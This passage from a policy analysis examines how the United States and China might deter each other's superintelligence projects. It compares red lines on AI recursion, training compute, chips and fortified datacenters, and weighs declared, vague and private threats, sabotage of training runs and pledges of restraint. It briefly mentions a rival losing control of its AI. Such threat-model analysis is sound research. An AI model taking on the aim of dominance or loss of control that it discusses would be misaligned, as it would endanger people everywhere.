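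A red line set at an amount of training compute is hard for outsiders to check. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run would reach the limit in about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about 96 days on 30,000. Satellite images and electricity use may help an outsider estimate how many chips a site contains, but they do not show how many of those chips are training the same model, or for how long. Some could be answering customers' questions instead.

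A developer could also get more out of each operation. If the efficiency of training methods doubled every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what had once taken eight times as many operations. AI Frontiers warns that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may reveal as much about a rival's progress as its hardware does. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built for considerably less than leading American models had cost and released in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

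A limit on the number of operations used in training would apply equally to a large model for weather forecasting or drug discovery and to one built to automate AI research. But it would probably leave rivals more time to respond than a red line at recursive self-improvement, since a training run lasts weeks or months and the finished model may still be far from superintelligence. The exact limit would be arbitrary, like a cap on uranium centrifuges. Delaney expects a developer could increase the size of its runs so gradually that no single run would seem to justify an attack.

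### Chips and the factories that make them

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the concentration of chips in datacenters or the manufacture of advanced chips. It argues that waiting for automated researchers means reacting at the last possible moment. By then, an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software, would be only a short step from a decisive weapon, such as one that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A developer needs chips before any of this, whatever its model turns out to be able to do.

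Large AI datacenters are also comparatively easy to find and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe them as costing billions of dollars and giving off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. As long as frontier AI needs such large concentrations of chips, a red line around them comes closest to meeting MIRI's three conditions.

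AI development may not stay centralized, since a developer could spread its chips over many sites or rent chips in other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help if that happens, but AI Frontiers objects that the tools do not exist yet and might not arrive in time.

A hardware line would also catch more harmless work than any other. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. MIRI wants to stop advanced AI from being developed at all, and accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits. Better monitoring would not settle its disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to allow most development and forbid only the most dangerous kind.

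A red line on the number of chips a rival holds would also be hard to set because existing datacenters already contain many. If the limit were below the rival's current stock, the rival would have to switch some chips off, so the threat would be compellence rather than deterrence. If it were above that stock, the rival could keep adding chips up to an arbitrary number. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a threat against chip-making would be hard to separate from the dispute over the island.

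### Hidden or fortified datacenters

A state could instead object to a rival's attempt to protect its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI development in ways others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival did so anyway and ignored demands for transparency, they think other states would have ample confirmation of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

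Satellites can spot tunneling and air defenses around a datacenter, but they can't show that a company has encrypted its models or started vetting its staff. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch each other's projects and sabotage them with software instead of missiles. But a company that leaves itself open to foreign monitoring and sabotage also risks theft. AI Frontiers points out that spying on a project to monitor it differs little from spying to copy it. Ordinary companies also have good reason to protect their datacenters against criminals and terrorists.

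A red line against fortified datacenters fails MIRI's test that the feared outcome must lie beyond the line, because a rival could build superintelligence in an ordinary datacenter and risk an attack. The time available to respond also depends on when the threatening state notices the construction. Building underground takes years, but once a site is finished and out of reach of bombs, the chance to attack it may have gone. Israel faced this problem at Fordow, where Iran started up its underground plant despite Israel's warnings. Any threat to attack datacenters also gives a rival a reason to fortify them, so drawing one of the other red lines makes this one more likely to be crossed for purely defensive reasons.

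### Comparing the candidates

| Possible trigger | What outsiders could see | How a rival could evade it | Harmless work it would catch | Time left after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Very little without inspectors or spies | Keep people in nominal charge, or automate 95 percent | Little | Disputed: days to years |
| Named capabilities | Abilities of released models only | Keep the model internal | Cyber defense, vaccine research, programming tools | From none to years, depending on the capability |
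| Size of a training run | The site and its power use, but not the run | Use better methods, or enlarge runs slowly | Large models for science and business | Probably months or more |
| Concentration of chips or chip-making | Large datacenters, factories and chip sales | Spread chips over many sites, or rent them abroad | Most large-scale computing | Probably the longest, perhaps years |
| Hiding or fortifying datacenters | Excavation and air defenses, but not software security | Use ordinary buildings | Normal protection against crime and terrorism | Years at the start of construction, perhaps none at the end |

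Earlier red lines generally make violations easier to detect and leave more time to respond, but they also threaten more ordinary work. They may be less credible, because a rival could well doubt that a government would risk war over a chip order years before anyone could show that the chips were dangerous. A threat to stop a recursion in progress would be easier to believe, if the threatening state could detect the recursion.

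### What AI researchers think of red lines

Many AI researchers share the concern about recursion without agreeing that red lines are the answer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of those interviewed worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from nonprofits and other parts of industry.

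The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments." The response could be a new law or a pause in development, so the answers are not opinions about military threats. Even so, participants were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and supporters also saw problems with them.

One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecaster said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear. For example, another participant thought AI that could complete 40-hour tasks would be an important benchmark. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would go from 39 hours to 40 in less than a week, and it is hard to see why the 40th hour should matter more than the 39th. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better,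 but participants found it hard to define. One pointed out that even software that makes other programs run faster could count.

Some participants also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a leading AI company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and others thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. There were also doubts about timing, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be no help when it was needed. Another company researcher thought that passing a threshold such as automated research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A former company researcher defended red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

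Almost all participants favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Without it, someone could easily cross a red line unnoticed. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

Field and colleagues' sample was small and not random. They found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and used an AI model to help classify some of the answers. The interviews took place about a year before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, which may have changed some participants' minds.

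A professor in China told the interviewers that people there mostly did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese AI companies were more interested in making money from applications. Delaney similarly writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Officials who shared those doubts might find an American warning about recursion puzzling, or take it as a sign that recursion was worth trying.

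## Should a threat against AI projects be declared, left vague or renounced?

A government that wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence has no ideal red line to announce, because every candidate trigger is hard to see, easy to evade or harmful to ordinary work. Some strategists would announce one anyway. Others would start with a vague line and make it clearer over time, or threaten only those who attack their own country's projects. A few would give up the threat.

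### Announcing a line in advance

If a government declares a red line, its rival knows how far it can safely go. Declaring the line also gives the government a reason to decide on its response and seek support before a crisis, which President Obama failed to do over Syria. MIRI favors a clearly declared line and would draw it early, at chips and the factories that make them.

The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development offers no unmistakable event that could serve as a red line. A nuclear attack is hard to confuse with anything else. The victim can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them and expects enough of its own weapons to survive for a devastating reply. AI companies, however, improve their systems a little at a time, often out of sight. If the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence,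 China has no obvious point at which to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja think much of this comparison is irrelevant because MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds, so it does not matter whether the threatening state could survive a first strike. This answers several items on Wildeford and Delaney's list, but deciding what should trigger action remains a problem and probably becomes harder. A state that plans to prevent must choose one ordinary-looking development as the last safe moment to act, while a state that plans to retaliate can wait for a missile attack.

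The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is also less sharp than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. For countries outside the officially recognized nuclear powers, they say, the red line is building the weapons, and they call that line clear and visible too. Yet scholars still disagree about which countries were pursuing a bomb, and Israel kept moving its line on Iran. Governments have gone to war over nuclear programs without agreeing on where the line was, so the nuclear precedent is a poor argument for leaving an AI red line unclear.

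A government that declares a red line invites other governments to apply it to its own companies. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. If Washington declared that such research justified an attack, American companies might well cross the line first, and Beijing could cite that declaration to justify sabotaging them. An American president would therefore need the power to stop American companies from crossing the line before threatening other countries' companies.

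Wildeford and Delaney add that most people now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a datacenter as outrageous, and a declared line would have to reverse both judgments. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attacks on datacenters have already become less unthinkable since Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But a wartime attack on a company's buildings is poor evidence that other governments would accept a peacetime attack meant to stop research.

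### Starting vague and becoming clearer

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line set in advance. They want to use precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication to shape how a rival sees its risks. They concede that a threshold with as little content as "AGI" wouldn't influence anyone. In their view, the first line could be loose but should have some content, such as a warning against using huge numbers of AI systems to design their successors without people. Governments would then discuss in detail how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

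Starting with a vague red line and clarifying it over time suits a technology that keeps changing, because a government that fixed an exact limit today might find next year that the dangerous work had moved elsewhere. This approach can also begin without a treaty. Its main weakness is that the line is vaguest at the start, when neither side has much practice at interpreting the other's behavior, and diplomats may not clarify it before companies reach it.

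A more basic objection is that the threat may not deter even if the rival understands it perfectly. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argued that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. It might as well try. A small calculation shows when this holds. Suppose a rival can keep ordinary AI worth S by staying below the line, or spend c on a project worth G if it succeeds. Saboteurs stop the project with probability p, and their attack also costs the rival its ordinary AI. The rival goes ahead when:

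(1 − p) × G − c > S

Take G = 100 and c = 10. If the line forbids nearly all useful AI, so that S is 0, sabotage must succeed at least 90 percent of the time to deter the rival. If the rival can keep AI worth 50, a 40 percent success rate is enough. A rival with a valuable alternative has more to lose, which is a good reason to tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose. But they also describe superintelligence as a route to total dominance, which suggests a much larger G. If G is 1,000, sabotage must succeed 94 percent of the time even when the rival can keep AI worth 50.

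Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods to avoid the worst attacks. They hope to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to an AI race but argues that deterrence could not plausibly halt progress for good, because algorithms and hardware keep improving. On both accounts, the threat can provide a delay, and its value depends on whether governments use that delay to build a more durable arrangement.

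Sabotage cannot warn a rival about a red line if the rival mistakes it for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that never learns who was responsible. That may be true of a state deciding whether to start a project, but a company whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame its own engineers. Stuxnet's designers reportedly wanted Iran to blame its broken centrifuges on faulty parts or incompetence, which helped the worm do damage but made it useless as a warning.

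A saboteur who wants to warn a rival has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and say what the rival must stop doing. The rival then knows whom to retaliate against. It may also do the opposite of what the saboteur wanted, as Iran did when it stepped up enrichment after the 2021 explosion at Natanz.

### Do vague threats protect the power grid?

Hendrycks and Khoja cite American cyber policy as evidence that a threat can work without a precise threshold. They write that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, but no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

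The American grid might have been safe even without the nuclear threat. In peacetime, a foreign government has little to gain by blacking out American cities, and it would have to expect conventional retaliation whatever the generals had said about nuclear weapons. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to deter them, which gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support. But Russia was already backing a war in eastern Ukraine, so it had a reason to attack the Ukrainian grid that it didn't have for attacking the American one.

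Intrusions below the threshold are a bigger problem for the analogy. In February 2024, American security agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations and kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis or war. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that the United States lacks both the defenses and the credible deterrent to counter China's hacking. They want Washington to penalize Chinese operations and make American networks more resilient.

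The nuclear hint may therefore have helped to prevent a catastrophic attack, but it has not prevented preparations for one. Victims would notice a nationwide blackout at once. A hidden foothold in a water company's network harms nobody until someone uses it, and no president would start a nuclear war over it. A rival's AI research is much more like the foothold, because it happens out of sight and does no damage while it is under way. MAIM is supposed to stop the research at that stage, but in the cyber domain deterrence has its weakest record against this kind of activity.

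Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat to argue against MAIM. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, as a warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. The review referred more broadly to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure, and did not define "significant". China would have to weigh that warning before sabotaging an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks as well as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, they should also deter some of the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

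The contradiction is smaller for mild sabotage. China might risk spoiling a training run, since that would probably count as one more intrusion below the threshold. But MIRI objected that a developer can start again after mild sabotage. An attack large enough to stop an American project permanently would be much more likely to reach the level at which the nuclear warning applied.

### Who would play the court?

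The other analogy comes from law. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. They add that tax law, one of the few areas without such terms, is particularly fragile.

Their remark about tax law is partly right, because people do look for loopholes in detailed rules, as Guzansky warned about detailed red lines. But tax law also has loose terms. The American tax code lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including a "reasonable" allowance for salaries, and tax officials and companies regularly argue in court about what these words mean.

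Courts make vague terms like "reasonable care" workable. When a company and its neighbor disagree about whether the company took such care, a judge or jury with no stake in the dispute hears both sides and decides. Other companies read the decision and adjust. After enough cases, the standard becomes fairly specific for the most common situations. Anyone who thinks a court got it wrong can appeal.

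A state that threatened a rival's AI project would set the standard, judge whether the rival had broken it and carry out the punishment. It would also gain from finding a violation, since the punishment would set back a competitor. The rival could contest the finding only by protesting or retaliating. It would also have no past cases to show how the standard is applied, and the first case might end in an airstrike. In the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, a government could say in advance how it would treat a hypothetical case, which could provide some of the missing guidance but not an impartial judge.

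Courts also decide what "reasonable" means partly by looking at what others in the same trade do. In AI, that test would favor the rival. If the leading American companies are all automating their research, a Chinese company that did the same could say it was following ordinary practice.

The law is also less tolerant of vagueness when the penalty is severe. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people cannot understand, and the Supreme Court has said it accepts more imprecision in laws with civil penalties because mistakes do less harm. A country that misjudges an AI red line could lose its datacenters or end up at war, whereas a company that misjudges reasonable care usually pays damages, so by the same reasoning the country should get a clearer warning. Calfee and Craswell showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either too cautious or not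 cautious enough, and in a standoff over AI, too little caution could start a war.

An international body could do part of a court's job by gathering evidence and reporting whether a country has broken its commitments, as the IAEA and the OPCW do for nuclear and chemical weapons. Neither decides whether anyone should attack that country, and no similar body exists for AI. The UN Security Council can authorize force, but the United States and China each have a veto. The nearest practical substitute for a court might be a panel of technical experts whom both governments trusted to judge whether a recursion was under way. Each government would still decide how to respond.

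### Threatening the saboteurs instead

Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM. It could protect its AI projects against attack, promise massive retaliation against any attacker, and make it hard for China to tell how advanced the projects were. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a world in which states sabotage each other without agreeing on red lines. It would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory in AI, which MAIM is designed to prevent.

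The red line would be much easier to recognize because a physical attack on a datacenter is a distinct event, though covert sabotage might be hard to trace. But a government that hid its progress would encourage a frightened rival to assume the worst, as happened with Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious version of this policy in *AI Security Priorities*. They want the US government to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI, but they do not propose threatening other countries' AI projects. They argue that a foreign government may currently reasonably conclude that an attack carries acceptable risk, because private companies own most advanced AI and the US government has never said what it would do to defend it.

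Gekker and colleagues recommend two versions of the policy. Officials would first write a detailed internal version, most of it classified, to guide the many agencies involved. From this they would derive a short, deliberately less specific public statement. It could signal red lines clearly while keeping possible responses and intelligence sources secret. A vague public statement would rest on decisions officials had already made, unlike Obama's warning to Syria.

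The authors admit that no office currently has the job of producing such a policy. They suggest that outside researchers begin by working out what level of response should follow different acts, such as stealing a model or sabotaging a datacenter. Lawyers would also have to determine which responses existing law allows. Attribution is another weakness, because American agencies can usually tell who carried out a major cyberattack but find it harder to prove this in public. Naming certain AI assets as strategic could also show rivals which ones are worth attacking.

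More than 20 experts helped choose the paper's priorities through interviews and a workshop, but individual specialists wrote the detailed recommendations. The split between a private and a public policy is therefore an informed judgment that no one has tested on AI.

A government could use this two-part design for a threat against a rival's project, but it would know less about whether the rival had crossed the line. An American company that discovers a theft can report it to Washington, whereas nobody in a Chinese laboratory is likely to report a recursion. If Washington adopted both policies, it would be threatening to punish China for sabotaging American AI while reserving the right to sabotage China's. Hendrycks and Khoja would defend sabotaging a bid for dominance as self-defense, but each side could use that argument to justify sabotaging the other's project.

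### Promising not to attack

Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote the earlier critique of MAIM with Rehman, have each since helped propose an alternative. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two governments could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

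His case depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, instead of one leap. A system might excel at programming long before it mastered biology or strategy. Even a brilliant scientific idea would need testing, and factories would need time to turn it into weapons. If no single advance would give a country lasting dominance, its rivals have no good reason to start a war to prevent one.

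Mazarr also doubts that anyone could carry out the threat. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If both sides took the threat seriously, each would search the other's research for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because of a mistake. The earlier RAND essay called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

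Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such criticism by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their models. A promise would not remove that motive. Mazarr partly agrees. He writes that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing, and that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might attack even if they were wrong. He thinks neither government currently expects such a shift, but that one clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change that.

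Gradual progress may not be as reassuring as Mazarr hopes. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month lead is tolerable at a steady pace. But if automation made the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader would make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic is far from that, and Mazarr could answer that faster research would not speed up factory construction. Still, a rival that saw the gap widening might act before it knew how much the gap would matter.

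India and Pakistan have kept a similar promise. In 1988, they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even during military crises. The agreement is easy to monitor because the bombing of a reactor would be obvious. A pledge that also covered secret sabotage would be much harder to check, and a government that broke it could blame criminals or a software fault. AI companies might also object to giving a foreign government a list of their datacenters, though the largest are already visible in satellite images.

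The pledge is one of four parts of Mazarr's plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. He considers the last part the most important. It includes better cybersecurity and disaster recovery, along with hiding, dispersing and defending the country's AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a single attack.

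Some of these parts conflict. If both countries hid and dispersed their AI projects, each would find it harder to gather the intelligence that is supposed to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja would also see heavy fortification as a possible sign of aggression. A government could reduce this problem by protecting its datacenters without hiding them, much as each side in the Cold War knew roughly how many missile submarines the other had but could not find them all.

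In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies less on promises. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop defenses against any new weapons a rival's AI made possible. It would concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open however the technology developed, rather than trying to win the race at all costs or limit how fast anyone advanced.

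Under this strategy, the United States would prepare for a rival's success instead of trying to prevent it, so it would not need to find a red line or get China to agree to anything or believe anything about American intentions. But the strategy assumes that the preparations can keep up with the rival's progress. If one country's AI could disable another's nuclear forces within weeks of a breakthrough, a country that planned to absorb the shock and then respond might no longer be able to. The strategy also does little about a rival that loses control of its own AI, which could endanger people everywhere. Better defenses would help with some accidents, but only stopping the project would remove the danger.

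### What a government would have to prepare

| Approach | What the government needs beforehand | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared line | A trigger its spies can check, an agreed response and control over its own companies | The rival stops just short of the line, or crosses it and exposes a bluff |
| Vague line, clarified through talks | A private view of the trigger, officials allowed to discuss it and sabotage it can keep limited | The rival guesses wrong, or takes a warning for the start of a war |
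| Threat against saboteurs | Better security, proof of who attacked and a range of penalties | A well-protected project looks like a bid for dominance |
| Pledge not to attack | Official limits on its own military and spies, and a way to investigate suspected sabotage | One side cheats in secret, or drops the pledge when it becomes frightened |
| Riding out a rival's success | Spare computing capacity, stronger infrastructure and defenses against new weapons | The rival's AI advances faster than the defenses |

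A president could announce a red line in an afternoon, whereas protecting a country's datacenters would take years. This may make threats more attractive than they should be, because a leader faces the hard choice between carrying out a threat and backing down only if the rival ignores it.

Governments can't freely combine these approaches. MAIM depends on each side's projects staying exposed, while resilience makes them harder to attack. A country that fortified its own datacenters while still threatening everyone else's would appear to be preparing to win. Silence is easier to combine with the other approaches. A government could strengthen its defenses without threatening attacks or promising restraint, but it would forgo both the deterrent effect of a threat and the reassurance of a pledge.

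### Rehearsing the decision

In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends a crisis exercise that would help Washington find out whether it was prepared to act against a Chinese AGI project. This recommendation does not call for an attack or a public red line. The report also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the resources that go into AGI and the performance of leading systems. Without it, officials could not tell when a line had been crossed. The report further recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

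The CNAS report is also more skeptical about AGI than its recommendations might suggest. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence. He adds that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably. A realistic exercise would therefore have to give the players incomplete and contradictory evidence and see whether they could agree.

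Press coverage focused on the use of force, with typical headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The report does discuss strikes, but a French technology site's article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as writing that they would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Wilkins quotes him on a milder option, in which the country that is behind sabotages the leading country's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

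According to press accounts, he made a different point at the launch event, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That is close to asking for a private red line, because deciding what evidence would justify an attack largely defines what would trigger one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, rejected the whole idea, telling the press that striking datacenters because of how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness".

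Washington could use an existing format for an exercise like the one Stokes wants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises RAND has run about the arrival of AGI. In each, someone playing the national security adviser leads the other players through an acute crisis for American security. Washington's exercise would narrow the discussion to intervention, and could also include people playing members of Congress, allied leaders and company executives.

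If the players would not attack even on strong evidence, a public threat would be a bluff, and officials would do better to learn that in an exercise than after making the threat. If the players attacked on weak evidence, the government would have good reason to tighten the limits on its own decisions before warning anyone else. Neither result would show what real leaders would do under pressure, but either would be useful to know before a president chose between a red line, a vague warning and a pledge not to attack.

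An exercise can also frighten the country it is about. Chinese commentators reacted to the proposal before anyone had held an exercise, and a foreign government that hears of one can't easily tell whether the Americans are studying an attack or planning one.

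## How could Washington and Beijing tell each other where the lines are?

If an exercise helped American officials settle on a trigger, they would still have to decide whom to tell. They could announce it publicly, keep it secret, or tell Beijing privately. General Gerasimov did something similar when he told General Milley the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

### The case for a private warning

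In the model in Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. A private threat is less credible because the leader who makes it can drop it without audience costs. But secrecy also protects the leader who receives the threat. Giving in to a public threat makes that leader look weak at home, so he or she may prefer to risk a war.

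A made-up example shows how a private threat can deter as well as a public one, even if the rival finds it less credible. Suppose a rival gains 50 by continuing with a project and loses 100 if the threatening state responds. After a public threat, the rival puts the chance of a response at 90 percent, but its leader would lose 40 at home by backing down. Continuing is worth 50 − 90 = −40, the same as backing down. After a private threat, the rival puts the chance at only 50 percent, but its leader would lose nothing by backing down. Continuing is worth 50 − 50 = 0, again the same as backing down.

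Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903, the two governments referred it to a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would draw the border himself if the panel failed to agree. The British judge sided with the Americans, and London never had to admit that it had yielded to a threat. But the American legal claim was fairly strong, so the judge might have voted the same way without the warning.

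Kurizaki's argument holds only if a leader can give in unnoticed. A government could probably get a company to postpone a training run without saying why, but it would struggle to hide the closure of a large datacenter or the arrival of foreign inspectors. The threatening government must also keep quiet about its success, which politicians may find difficult.

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager explains why a rival might believe a threat made only in words. He argues that even a private threat can damage relations, because the threatened state may arm itself or look for new allies. A government that cared little about the issue would not take that risk, so the threat shows that it cares. Trager's later work adds that a rival can also learn from the size of a demand. A government that asks a rival to stop all large training runs may lose the chance of a smaller concession,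 such as keeping people in charge of AI research. If it makes the larger demand anyway, the rival can infer that the smaller concession would not satisfy the government.

The first of these mechanisms assumes that the two states have a relationship worth protecting. The United States and China are already arming against each other, so one more private warning may do little damage and therefore reveal little. The second assumes that a smaller concession was available.

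### Do governments believe what they hear in private?

The best evidence comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used machine learning on more than 18,000 documents to compare Soviet statements and actions with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced those judgments most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier.

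*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, by contrast, reports a survey experiment with 1,203 US citizens. Both kinds of threat made respondents think a country would stand firm, but public threats worked slightly better. The Berlin documents are more useful because they record officials judging real threats. But they cover a single crisis, in which Khrushchev kept setting public deadlines and letting them pass, so American officials may have learned to discount his public threats.

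Washington has misjudged a private Chinese warning before. In early October 1950, as American-led forces advanced through Korea, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into the North. South Korean troops would not count, so the trigger was precise. But the United States, which had no diplomats in Beijing, distrusted the ambassador and suspected a bluff, and its troops crossed within days.

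China then sent its army into Korea in secret, which gave it the advantage of surprise but no chance to deter the Americans. Schelling found this hard to explain, because an early and conspicuous deployment might have persuaded them to stop.

### Can sabotage carry a message?

Because actions impressed the White House more than words, a government might hope that a small act of sabotage would prove it was serious. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. The rival can learn this only if it notices the sabotage, recognizes it as deliberate and works out what it was for.

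Large training runs often break down without anyone attacking them. While training one of its Llama 3 models, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and blamed most of them on hardware. Engineers who deal with this many faults could easily overlook one caused by an attack.

More serious damage would be easier to notice but might still look accidental. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone is sabotaging its work. Ordinary faults spoil one run in five, and a saboteur would spoil every run. After one spoiled run, the company should raise its estimate to about 36 percent, after two in a row to about 74 percent, and after three to about 93 percent. A saboteur who wanted to be noticed might therefore have to strike several times, and each attack would add to the risk of retaliation.

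A Chinese developer that blamed Washington would still not know what it had done wrong. It might conclude that the Americans objected to its automated research, that they were protecting their own companies' lead or, during a crisis over Taiwan, that they were preparing for war. Only the first explanation would give it a reason to change its research.

Rival governments can sometimes communicate well through secret actions. Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018), the subject of ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, argues that they often know about each other's covert operations and keep quiet to avoid a wider war. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea, and American intelligence knew, but neither government said so publicly. Their silence let both avoid pressure to escalate, much as a private threat lets a leader back down without humiliation. But the Americans could hear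 Russian on the radio and see which targets the pilots were defending, while a corrupted training run offers no such clues.

A saboteur would therefore have to add a private message, which the rival could publish or someone could leak. Either would make it harder for both leaders to back down.

### What if American companies cross first?

Beijing could use even a private warning against American companies. If the line were set at fully automated research and those companies kept a lead of about six months, they would be the only ones over it for that time.

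If Washington said that its own projects were safer or its intentions better, Beijing would have little reason to believe it. A demand that China stop while American companies continue would look like a bid for dominance. Such a demand would also weaken the threat behind it, because a rival that expects to fall far behind if it complies has less to lose by refusing.

Private companies, not governments, would cross the red lines. American officials could point out that they do not run Anthropic or OpenAI, but that might not persuade Beijing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat human champions at the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest add that the US Defense Department has given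 AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the distinction between company and state harder to defend.

Private ownership also makes it harder to yield quietly. Kurizaki's argument concerns a leader who can decide to comply with a threat. If Beijing privately objected to an American company's research, the president would first have to find out whether the objection was justified. METR's reviewers could not settle a similar question about Anthropic even with unusual access. The president would then have to persuade or compel the company to stop, and its executives, lawyers and investors would want to know why. Chinese leaders probably have more power over their companies, but they could also be slow to learn what those companies were doing.

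The two governments could avoid a double standard by applying the same line to both countries. This would burden the United States more at first, because its companies would have to stop sooner, and Congress might object to giving up a lead. A line some distance beyond what either country can do today would be easier to accept, but it would leave less time to respond if either crossed it.

### Promising not to attack a rival that complies

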